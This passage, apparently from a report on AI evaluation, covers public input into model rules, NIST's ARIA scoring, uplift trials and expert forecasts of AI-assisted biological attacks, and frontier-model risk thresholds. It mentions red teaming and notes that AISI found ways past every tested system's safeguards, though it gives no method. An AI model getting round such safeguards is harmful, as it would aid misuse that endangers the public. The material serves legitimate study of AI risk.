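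This is understandable, since a legal limit on a rate that nobody can measure well would be hard to enforce and could reward a company for using a classifier that misses more cases. A rise in California's referral counts will also be hard to interpret. It could mean that more users are suicidal, that the chatbot has more users, or that the company has lowered its classifier's cut-off and is catching people it used to miss. To tell these apart, the state would also need the number of users and the classifier's precision and recall.

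## Turning public judgements into rules and tests for language models

OpenAI decided for itself how to test ChatGPT for emotional reliance. Several projects have tried to give the public a say in such decisions about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Involving the public is harder here than in choosing a cut-off for cancer screening, because a chatbot answers questions on every subject and may need a different rule for each. A developer can use the public's opinions only if somebody turns them into instructions for training the model or tests that the model can pass or fail.

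### Opinions that come with conditions

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 488 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each use generative AI to learn their rights. They fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents described the risks and benefits of both uses, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained their ratings.

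The average rating was 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation, slightly above the neutral point. The EU AI Act classes mediation by AI as high-risk, but not a citizen's use of a chatbot for legal advice. The ratings don't support that distinction, possibly because the story was about a rental dispute, where the stakes are fairly low. Some respondents said they accepted AI because the case was simple, and they might have answered differently about child custody.

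The written reasons are more useful than the ratings for designing tests. AI errors were the most common worry for both uses. For mediation, the lack of a human element, such as empathy, came second. One respondent complained that AI is easily manipulated and often adopts the user's opinion. A developer could test for this by giving a model the same dispute twice, once as the tenant tells it and once as the landlord does, and checking whether its account of the law changes. Other objections don't lead to a test. For example, a better score would not answer the respondents who thought AI could never replace a judge.

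People who thought AI was generally fair and trustworthy were more likely to say that the benefits outweighed the risks. How much they said they knew about AI, and how often they used it, made no significant difference. So the ratings partly reflect a factual belief about how AI behaves, and test results could change that belief. Of the 858 people who started, 259 did not finish and 93 could not say afterwards what kind of dispute they had read about. Those who remained were probably more patient with long questionnaires than the average German, and quotas can't correct for that.

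*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a much larger survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents were also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work, in scenarios where AI had different effects on jobs and profits. Support for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected opinion across the political spectrum.

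These people seem to have been weighing consequences, so a simple "yes" to strict regulation is a poor guide to what they want. This also limits what a developer can do with their answers, because the same model may replace workers in one firm and lead another to hire. Whether the condition holds is therefore a question for impact studies and labour law.

### Voting on which risks to test

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to let the public choose what to test. The organisation, which experiments with public control of new technology, recruited 1,000 Americans in June 2023 who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with participants and responding to the report.

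Participants chose how to finish a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". A website showed them two possible endings at a time, and they picked the one they preferred or added their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings in the final pool, and participants wrote the rest. Each ending got a priority score based on how often participants picked it over another, and the five with the highest scores were all written by participants.

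The organisers concluded that people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and worried about overreliance and misuse. The lowest-ranked statement called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". The ranking shows which of the offered statements people preferred, but not how much of any risk they would accept.

The leading statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The organisers took this as a mandate to test for overreliance. But the statement combines two points, and some supporters may have wanted clearer explanations more than tests.

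After a discussion with six participants, the organisers also defined overreliance by three signs: people take less part in decisions, accept a model's output uncritically, and neglect other sources. They suggested comparing how often users believe misinformation from a model with how often they believe the same misinformation from a human source. If, to use invented figures, people believed 40% of false claims from a chatbot and 25% of the same claims from a person, the excess would be 15 percentage points. A good test would also include true claims, because otherwise someone who believes nothing a chatbot says would get a perfect score. The organisers also wanted longer studies of whether people lose skills, since no test before release could detect that.

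OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the discussion. In its reply, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to existing work such as its guidance for teachers and its network of outside testers. It did not promise a particular test, a date or a maximum rate. In 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests. That problem is related to the one the panel had ranked first but differs from it, since a person can believe a chatbot's errors without being attached to it.

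### From public votes to a trained model

In October 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project published an experiment that went all the way from public votes to a trained model. Anthropic was already using a method called Constitutional AI, which relies on a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it in the light of a principle and rewrites it. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then favours answers like the chosen ones. Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list. For Collective Constitutional AI, the public supplied a new one:

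1. About 1,000 American adults, recruited to resemble the population, used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.
2. Researchers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible.
3. Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that had strong support in both.
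4. The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "The AI should be honest", for example, would become "Choose the response that is most honest".
5. Anthropic trained one model on the public list and a similar one on its own list, and compared them.

About half of the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, race and disability. The bias test includes questions such as which of two people is bad with technology, when the text doesn't say. A model shows bias if it guesses from a stereotype instead of answering that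 nobody can know.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It doesn't show which principle reduced the bias, how much of the reduction was due to the researchers' rewording, or whether the participants would have recognised their wishes in the model's answers.

The researchers, acting as moderators, rejected some statements before most participants could vote on them. Other statements were left off the final list because they lost the vote or won it in only one of the two groups. A proposal that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights failed because the groups disagreed. The list therefore gave the model no public guidance on that question, though users will still raise it.

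### Ranking answers instead of principles

OpenAI took the opposite route in its collective alignment project, published in August 2025. It started with the Model Spec, its existing document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank several possible answers to each of a set of prompts on which values differ, and to explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the two rankings differed, the company looked for a change to the document that would account for people's preferences, and its staff decided which changes to make.

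Participants mostly agreed with the existing document. OpenAI adopted some clarifications and rejected or postponed other proposals. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the model write political material tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected allowing tailored political material because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and said that allowing erotica needed more research and product work.

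Both refusals may be sensible. Someone judging a single tailored leaflet has little reason to think about a million of them, and a company that can see the total effect knows something the participant doesn't. But the people who bear the risk of political manipulation did not make that decision either. OpenAI at least published the disagreement, so outsiders can argue with its reasons. OpenAI's work produced a revised document but, unlike Anthropic's, no comparison of models trained before and after the change.

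### Scoring what happens when people use a system

Rules and principles do not determine how a system behaves with real users. The US standards institute NIST addressed this in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST used three harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. A television guide that must not reveal plot twists represented systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner that must respect dietary needs represented the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner represented the risk of confident falsehoods.

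Each application could face three kinds of testing:

- In model testing, staff used fixed prompts, such as a request for a barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it as they normally might, and then answered a questionnaire.

Schwartz and colleagues explain that red teaming identifies possible failures and field testing shows how much they occur in regular use. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol in the red teaming, and 457 did. The organisers particularly invited people with relevant expertise, such as security specialists and lawyers. A group like this is good at finding faults, but it can't represent the public's view of which ones are acceptable.

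NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues. When they judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Even for topics like spoilers and recipes, they could not decide in 15% of these judgements. The counts mix attacks with ordinary use, so they don't measure how often a typical user would meet a failure.

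NIST combined the annotators' labels with testers' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published one example for each task.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

These scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each application did a different task and, as *Branching Out* (2025) notes, the calculation ignores measurement uncertainty. They do show why one kind of testing is not enough. The meal planner did badly on the fixed prompts but much better in ordinary use, and the TV guide did worst in ordinary use.

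How the scores are combined is also a value judgement. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. An average would have given the meal planner 4.2 instead of 6.3. Taking the worst score is cautious and makes sense if any one weakness could hurt someone, but improvements at the other two levels then don't change the overall score.

Another difficulty is that a combined score can hide what testers objected to. Field testers' answers gave the TV guide a 0, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. They also found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, each of which scored 5, and the combined user score was 5. A reader who saw only the combined score might think the guide had revealed spoilers, when testers had mostly complained that it was unhelpful.

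ARIA uses a questionnaire to ask people whether they would cook the suggested meal or take the suggested trip. The answers don't show whether anyone who cooked the meal had an allergic reaction, so this kind of field testing is not yet an impact study. ARIA also has no pass mark. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme, and that later versions will let agencies and industries adjust scores to their own risk tolerance.

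In August 2026, NIST (2026) opened a 60-day consultation on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for AI evaluation. In September, it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

Other organisers have used public testing to create repeatable tests. In late 2024 the Singaporean government and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues say that the exercise supplied data for new benchmarks, which Singapore is pursuing. Public testing suits harms that outsiders tend to miss, since someone who grew up hearing an insult will recognise it in a chatbot's answer when an English-speaking engineer does not. The Collective Intelligence Project has since built Weval, a public website where people can write and publish their own tests of AI models.

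### What an average can hide

All these projects reduce many opinions to a few numbers or sentences. The German survey shows how much can disappear on the way. Its ratings for legal consultation had a mean of 3.29 and a standard deviation of 1.13. Both of these invented samples of 100 people fit those figures:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 8 | 15 | 32 | 30 | 15 |
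| Sample B | 5 | 26 | 17 | 39 | 13 |

In sample A, 45 people think the benefits outweigh the risks and 23 disagree. In sample B, the figures are 52 and 31. A regulator can't work out from the mean and standard deviation whether a majority is in favour, or who the opponents are. If most of the opponents were people who struggle to describe a legal problem in writing, that would matter more than the average.

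Ranking risks can also leave the majority without a top priority. Suppose a third of people rank errors as the worst risk, then manipulation, then job losses. Another third rank manipulation first, then job losses, then errors, and the rest rank job losses first, then errors, then manipulation. Two-thirds then consider errors worse than manipulation, two-thirds consider manipulation worse than job losses, and two-thirds consider job losses worse than errors. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every such defect. One of his conditions was that the order of two options should not depend on opinions about a third. The 2023 assembly's scores can't meet this condition, because a statement's score depends on which others it is compared with, and the organisers wrote two-thirds of the statements.

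Polis offers a partial remedy for the neglect of minorities, which Anthropic's experiment used. Instead of counting everyone together, it multiplies the share who agree in each group (with a small correction for groups with few votes):

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂

Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. Statement X has the support of 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one, while statement Y has the support of 75% and 70%.

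| | Overall support | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 80% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 74% | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.53 |

A simple vote selects X, and the group score selects Y by a wide margin. The group score protects the smaller group from rules that most of its members oppose. But the software finds groups from voting patterns, so it will overlook a minority that is too small or too scattered to form one. Blind users, for instance, might vote like everyone else except on the few statements about screen readers. The method also favours statements that nobody minds, and it can block a rule that protects a minority if the majority dislikes it.

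A question's wording can affect the result as much as the arithmetic. The German respondents rated a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The averages were only 0.3 above neutral, so the reverse statement might have produced the opposite conclusion. Researchers can check this by giving each version to half the sample. Opinions also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found lower acceptance of AI in the second wave of a Swiss survey than in the first, so a model trained on the public's views from 2023 may not match those of 2026.

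People who agree on a principle can still disagree about how it applies to a case. Several German respondents valued neutrality, but some thought AI would be more neutral than a judge and others thought whoever typed first could sway it. Nearly everyone would vote for "the AI should be neutral" but then disagree about what a neutral answer to the tenant looks like. OpenAI's method avoids this by starting with people's rankings of answers, but many different rules can explain the same rankings, and the company picks one. The two methods could be used to check each other. Participants could vote on principles, see how a model trained on them handles hard cases, and then revise the principles.

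The most serious objection is that the companies choose the questions. In the 2023 assembly, moderators removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it. The statement would have given OpenAI little help in deciding what to measure, but removing it excluded the opinion that some risks are unacceptable however well a model scores. Amsterdam similarly continued with Smart Check after its advisers told it to stop. Without a way to record such opposition, these exercises are open to the charge of participation-washing.

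Defenders can reply that the alternative is usually no public input, and that companies did accept some ideas they had not proposed. A company could easily go further by letting an outside body write the questions, allowing "do not build this" as an answer, and publishing what it rejected and why. Participants would still have no veto. Where a model's errors could seriously harm people who never use it, a legislature has a better claim to decide than a company or a panel of 1,000 people recruited by that company.

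## Biological misuse: estimating added risk with trials and expert forecasts

If a language model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had never used it. Analysts can't estimate this risk from past cases because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, there is no record of biological attacks comparable to the decades of incident records in computer security. Researchers therefore rely on uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system, and on expert elicitation, which obtains probability estimates from specialists in a structured way.

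### Why a high score is not a probability

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This result alone is weak evidence about the chance of an attack, because an attacker must also want to kill large numbers of people, acquire enough practical skill, obtain the materials, and get past the safeguards of AI companies and DNA suppliers.

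A simple model multiplies these factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to cause an epidemic. One in 20 of them makes a serious attempt, 1 in 50 of those obtains the materials, and 1 in 100 of those has the skill to succeed. The expected number of attacks is then

1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. An AI model that doubled the success rate at the last step would raise the total to 0.02. If it also encouraged twice as many people to try, the total would be 0.04. Stricter checks on orders, which let only 1 in 500 obtain the materials, would bring it down to 0.004. A biology test bears mainly on the last factor, and even there it measures what the model knows, while the factor depends on what a person can do with the model's help.

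The factors may also be correlated. Someone who works in a laboratory is more likely both to have the skill and to get the materials, so multiplying population averages can underestimate the risk.

Intent is especially hard to observe, because a weapons programme and a vaccine laboratory may ask a chatbot some of the same questions. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked these chats voluntarily.

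### Early studies

The first uplift studies mostly tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In a 2023 classroom exercise, non-scientists got potentially dangerous information from chatbots, but the exercise had no comparison group. RAND then randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, and the models dated from summer 2023.

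*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence and described it as at an early stage and often speculative. It was still unclear whether a novice given good advice could carry it out. The few studies in real laboratories were short or had at most ten participants.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers.

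All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone on tasks that modelled the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

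The secondary results were more favourable to AI. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 68.8% against 55.3%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

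After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

### What the null result can rule out

The main confidence interval extends up to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, or about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not raise novices' success rate from 7% to 30%, but it is compatible with AI having doubled or halved the rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

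The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual two-sided test.

The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so the result does not mean that 5% of novices could make a dangerous virus. The trial may understate the danger in other ways. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of AI users never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks.

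### Why it does not carry over to current models

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at a task in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked manual skill.

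But many of the 56 had hedged by requesting wrong items as well as right ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate in the practical part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

This is a strong reason not to cite the trial as evidence that current models are safe, but it doesn't show how much current models help. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and only another trial could show what novices do with better advice.

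A related dispute is whether inexperience protects the public at all. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

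Trials like this one will probably always lag behind the models. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, and that developers released four leading models while it was running. In the METR post, one of the trial's authors proposes running a new trial every six months to check the faster tests that companies use before each release. That would work only if a company could still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model independently.

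### Other uplift studies

AI helps novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 people, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those using only the internet. The ratio of success rates is lower than the ratio of odds. For example, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, or 3.4 times as high.

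AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success for cell culture. In any of these studies, people who were already doing well may have asked the model more questions.

In Amazon's pre-release test of one of its own models, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some planned with the model, some without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were AI-assisted. The researchers called an improvement "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the length of the scale. They found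 no material uplift for biological attacks. They did find it for radiological attacks, so Amazon changed the model and retested it until the uplift no longer met the criteria.

The 10% rule is a value judgement with a large effect. If it were applied to the probability of success, a rise from 1% to 10% would not count, even though an attack would be ten times as likely to work. This matters for biology, where expert panels put the average chance that an AI-assisted plan would cause mass casualties as low as 2.6%. The outcome of this uplift study was itself a set of expert forecasts, because nobody could carry out the plans to check them.

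### The 2025 forecasts

Uplift studies also can't show how many people will attempt an attack. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

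The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That figure fell to 0.4% if companies also kept the weights of their most capable models private and protected those models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

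That forecast assumes safeguards work as described, but real safeguards vary in how well they work. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but it needed more than seven hours of expert effort for one model, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier.

Forecasters badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. After that result was known, the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, an outbreak that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median estimate was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the experts' earlier forecasts might suggest.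 This may be because the two panels had different members, but people may also react more strongly to a capability when they imagine it than when it arrives.

The original medians are also hard to reconcile. The experts estimated a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make influenza than if there were a high test score, even though the influenza scenario would be far more alarming.

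### From probability to expected deaths

Expected deaths per year equal the annual probability multiplied by the number of deaths if the event happens. The table uses 100,000 deaths, the minimum that counted in the 2025 study, so its figures are lower bounds on expected deaths at each probability.

| Median expert's assumption | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No particular AI capability | 0.3% | 300 |
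| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 |

Based on these medians, the test capability adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is an average over a few years with very high death tolls and many years with no such epidemic.

Disagreement among forecasters changes the answer far more than any row of the table. In the later panel, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that is the difference between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The full range is wider than this 200-fold gap, since half the panel gave figures at or beyond these two.

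Added risk depends on how severe an epidemic would be as well as how likely it is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses case studies, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events to model attacks by lone individuals. It concludes that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase of 0.85 percentage points is smaller than the one in the expert survey, but the report estimates that it would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

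### How researchers elicit and combine estimates

Elicitation starts with a precisely defined event, so that everyone answers the same question. The organisers choose participants with different expertise and may train them on practice questions with known answers. In a Delphi study, participants first give estimates privately, then see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The answers are anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a prominent participant.

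The organisers must then combine the answers, and how they do so can determine the result. Suppose five people estimate 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 2.3%. If the event would kill 100,000 people, these give 300 and 2,300 expected deaths a year. Using the median guards against one careless answer, as in the survey that compared jail with crime, but here it would also mean disregarding the fifth person's high estimate if she were the only one who understood the danger.

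Another approach is to ask about each step of an attack separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a method from SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, that uses Delphi studies, language models that simulate experts, and Monte Carlo simulation. The Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each step from the range the experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for the whole attack.

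Breaking the question into steps makes each one easier to discuss, but the errors multiply. If four steps are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 when the errors are independent, because some cancel out. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factor is 81. Experts who overestimate novices at one step may well do so at every step, so a simulation that assumes independent errors will give too narrow a range. Simulated experts are cheaper than real ones, but they may repeat the same mistakes.

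### What a good record can prove

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The laboratory trial was an unusual chance to check some of these forecasters on a related question. Parry and colleagues asked the panel of 77, who did not yet know the results, to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
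|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, but they were too ready to expect that it would help in the laboratory. The two sets of forecasts came from different panels, though both panels included specialists and superforecasters. The superforecasters came closest to the laboratory result, but one trial with nine successes is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

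Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. The participants may have learned from the results, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

The forecasters who most accurately predicted the trial's results had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18% beforehand, similar to the other forecasters' median. Their accuracy is some evidence that they understand how novices perform in laboratories. It is much weaker evidence that they know how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether DNA suppliers would stop them.

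A forecaster can also be reliable about events with a 20% chance and still confuse 0.01% with 1%. Checking a forecaster's 0.3% estimates would take about 1,000 unrelated questions, and even then only about three of the events would be expected to happen. Testing the epidemic forecast itself by waiting would take too long. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish the two.

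### Are such numbers better than none?

The case for expert elicitation is that governments and companies have to act before an attack occurs, and their decisions depend on how likely they think one is. Stating that likelihood as a probability lets others see where they disagree and challenge the estimate. In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls Delphi-style elicitation the critical source of uplift estimates because historical data is lacking.

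The objection is that a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement but is closer to an informed guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few experts know both AI development and the relevant field of risk. It leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how a particular capability translates into real uplift. The choice of panel also affects the estimate, because people who consider biological attacks likely may be more inclined to make a career of preventing them. In an earlier tournament, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%.

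How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. On the experts' medians, the safeguards in the 2025 study would prevent 850 expected deaths a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The bioterrorism model values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each, so the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year. If forecasters agreed on these proportions but disagreed about the baseline as much as the later panel did, that value would range from about $120 million at the lower quartile to $24 billion at the upper one. Safeguards that cost $50 million a year would be worthwhile anywhere in that range, so the government could adopt them without settling the true probability. If they cost $5 billion a year, whether they were worthwhile would depend on which experts the government believed.

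## Limits on catastrophic risk from the most capable models

A government can require cheap safeguards against biological attacks without settling how likely an attack is. Holding back a new AI model costs its developer far more, so that decision depends much more on how much risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from their most capable models, often called frontier models, would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them.

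The promise did not specify what the thresholds should measure. Companies could use estimated risk, the model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use it. Most chose capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks that cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, with thresholds at which a developer may pause until it has sufficient safeguards.

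Capabilities are easier to test than risks, because risks also depend on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that governments have much of the information about these factors that companies lack.

A capability threshold still involves a judgement about risk. If a company tightens its safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through making a virus, it has in effect accepted the risk from models below that level. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold set that way may be too strict if few attackers can get hold of the model, or too lax if many can.

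### Working back from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable. A company would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability becomes the threshold, and testers check whether a model has reached it.

Suppose a company will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody uses its model in an attack that kills 1,000 people (all figures here are invented). It expects 200 people a year to try. Model A would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10 million, which adds a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year and is within the limit. Model B is more capable and would raise it by 1 in 500,000, which adds a risk of 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit. The company should therefore set its capability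 threshold somewhere between A and B, and release B only with safeguards that stop at least 75% of attempts.

If the true risk is ten times higher than estimated, the safeguards for model B would have to stop 97.5% of attempts, and model A would be over the limit too. Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and safe design, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds for now.

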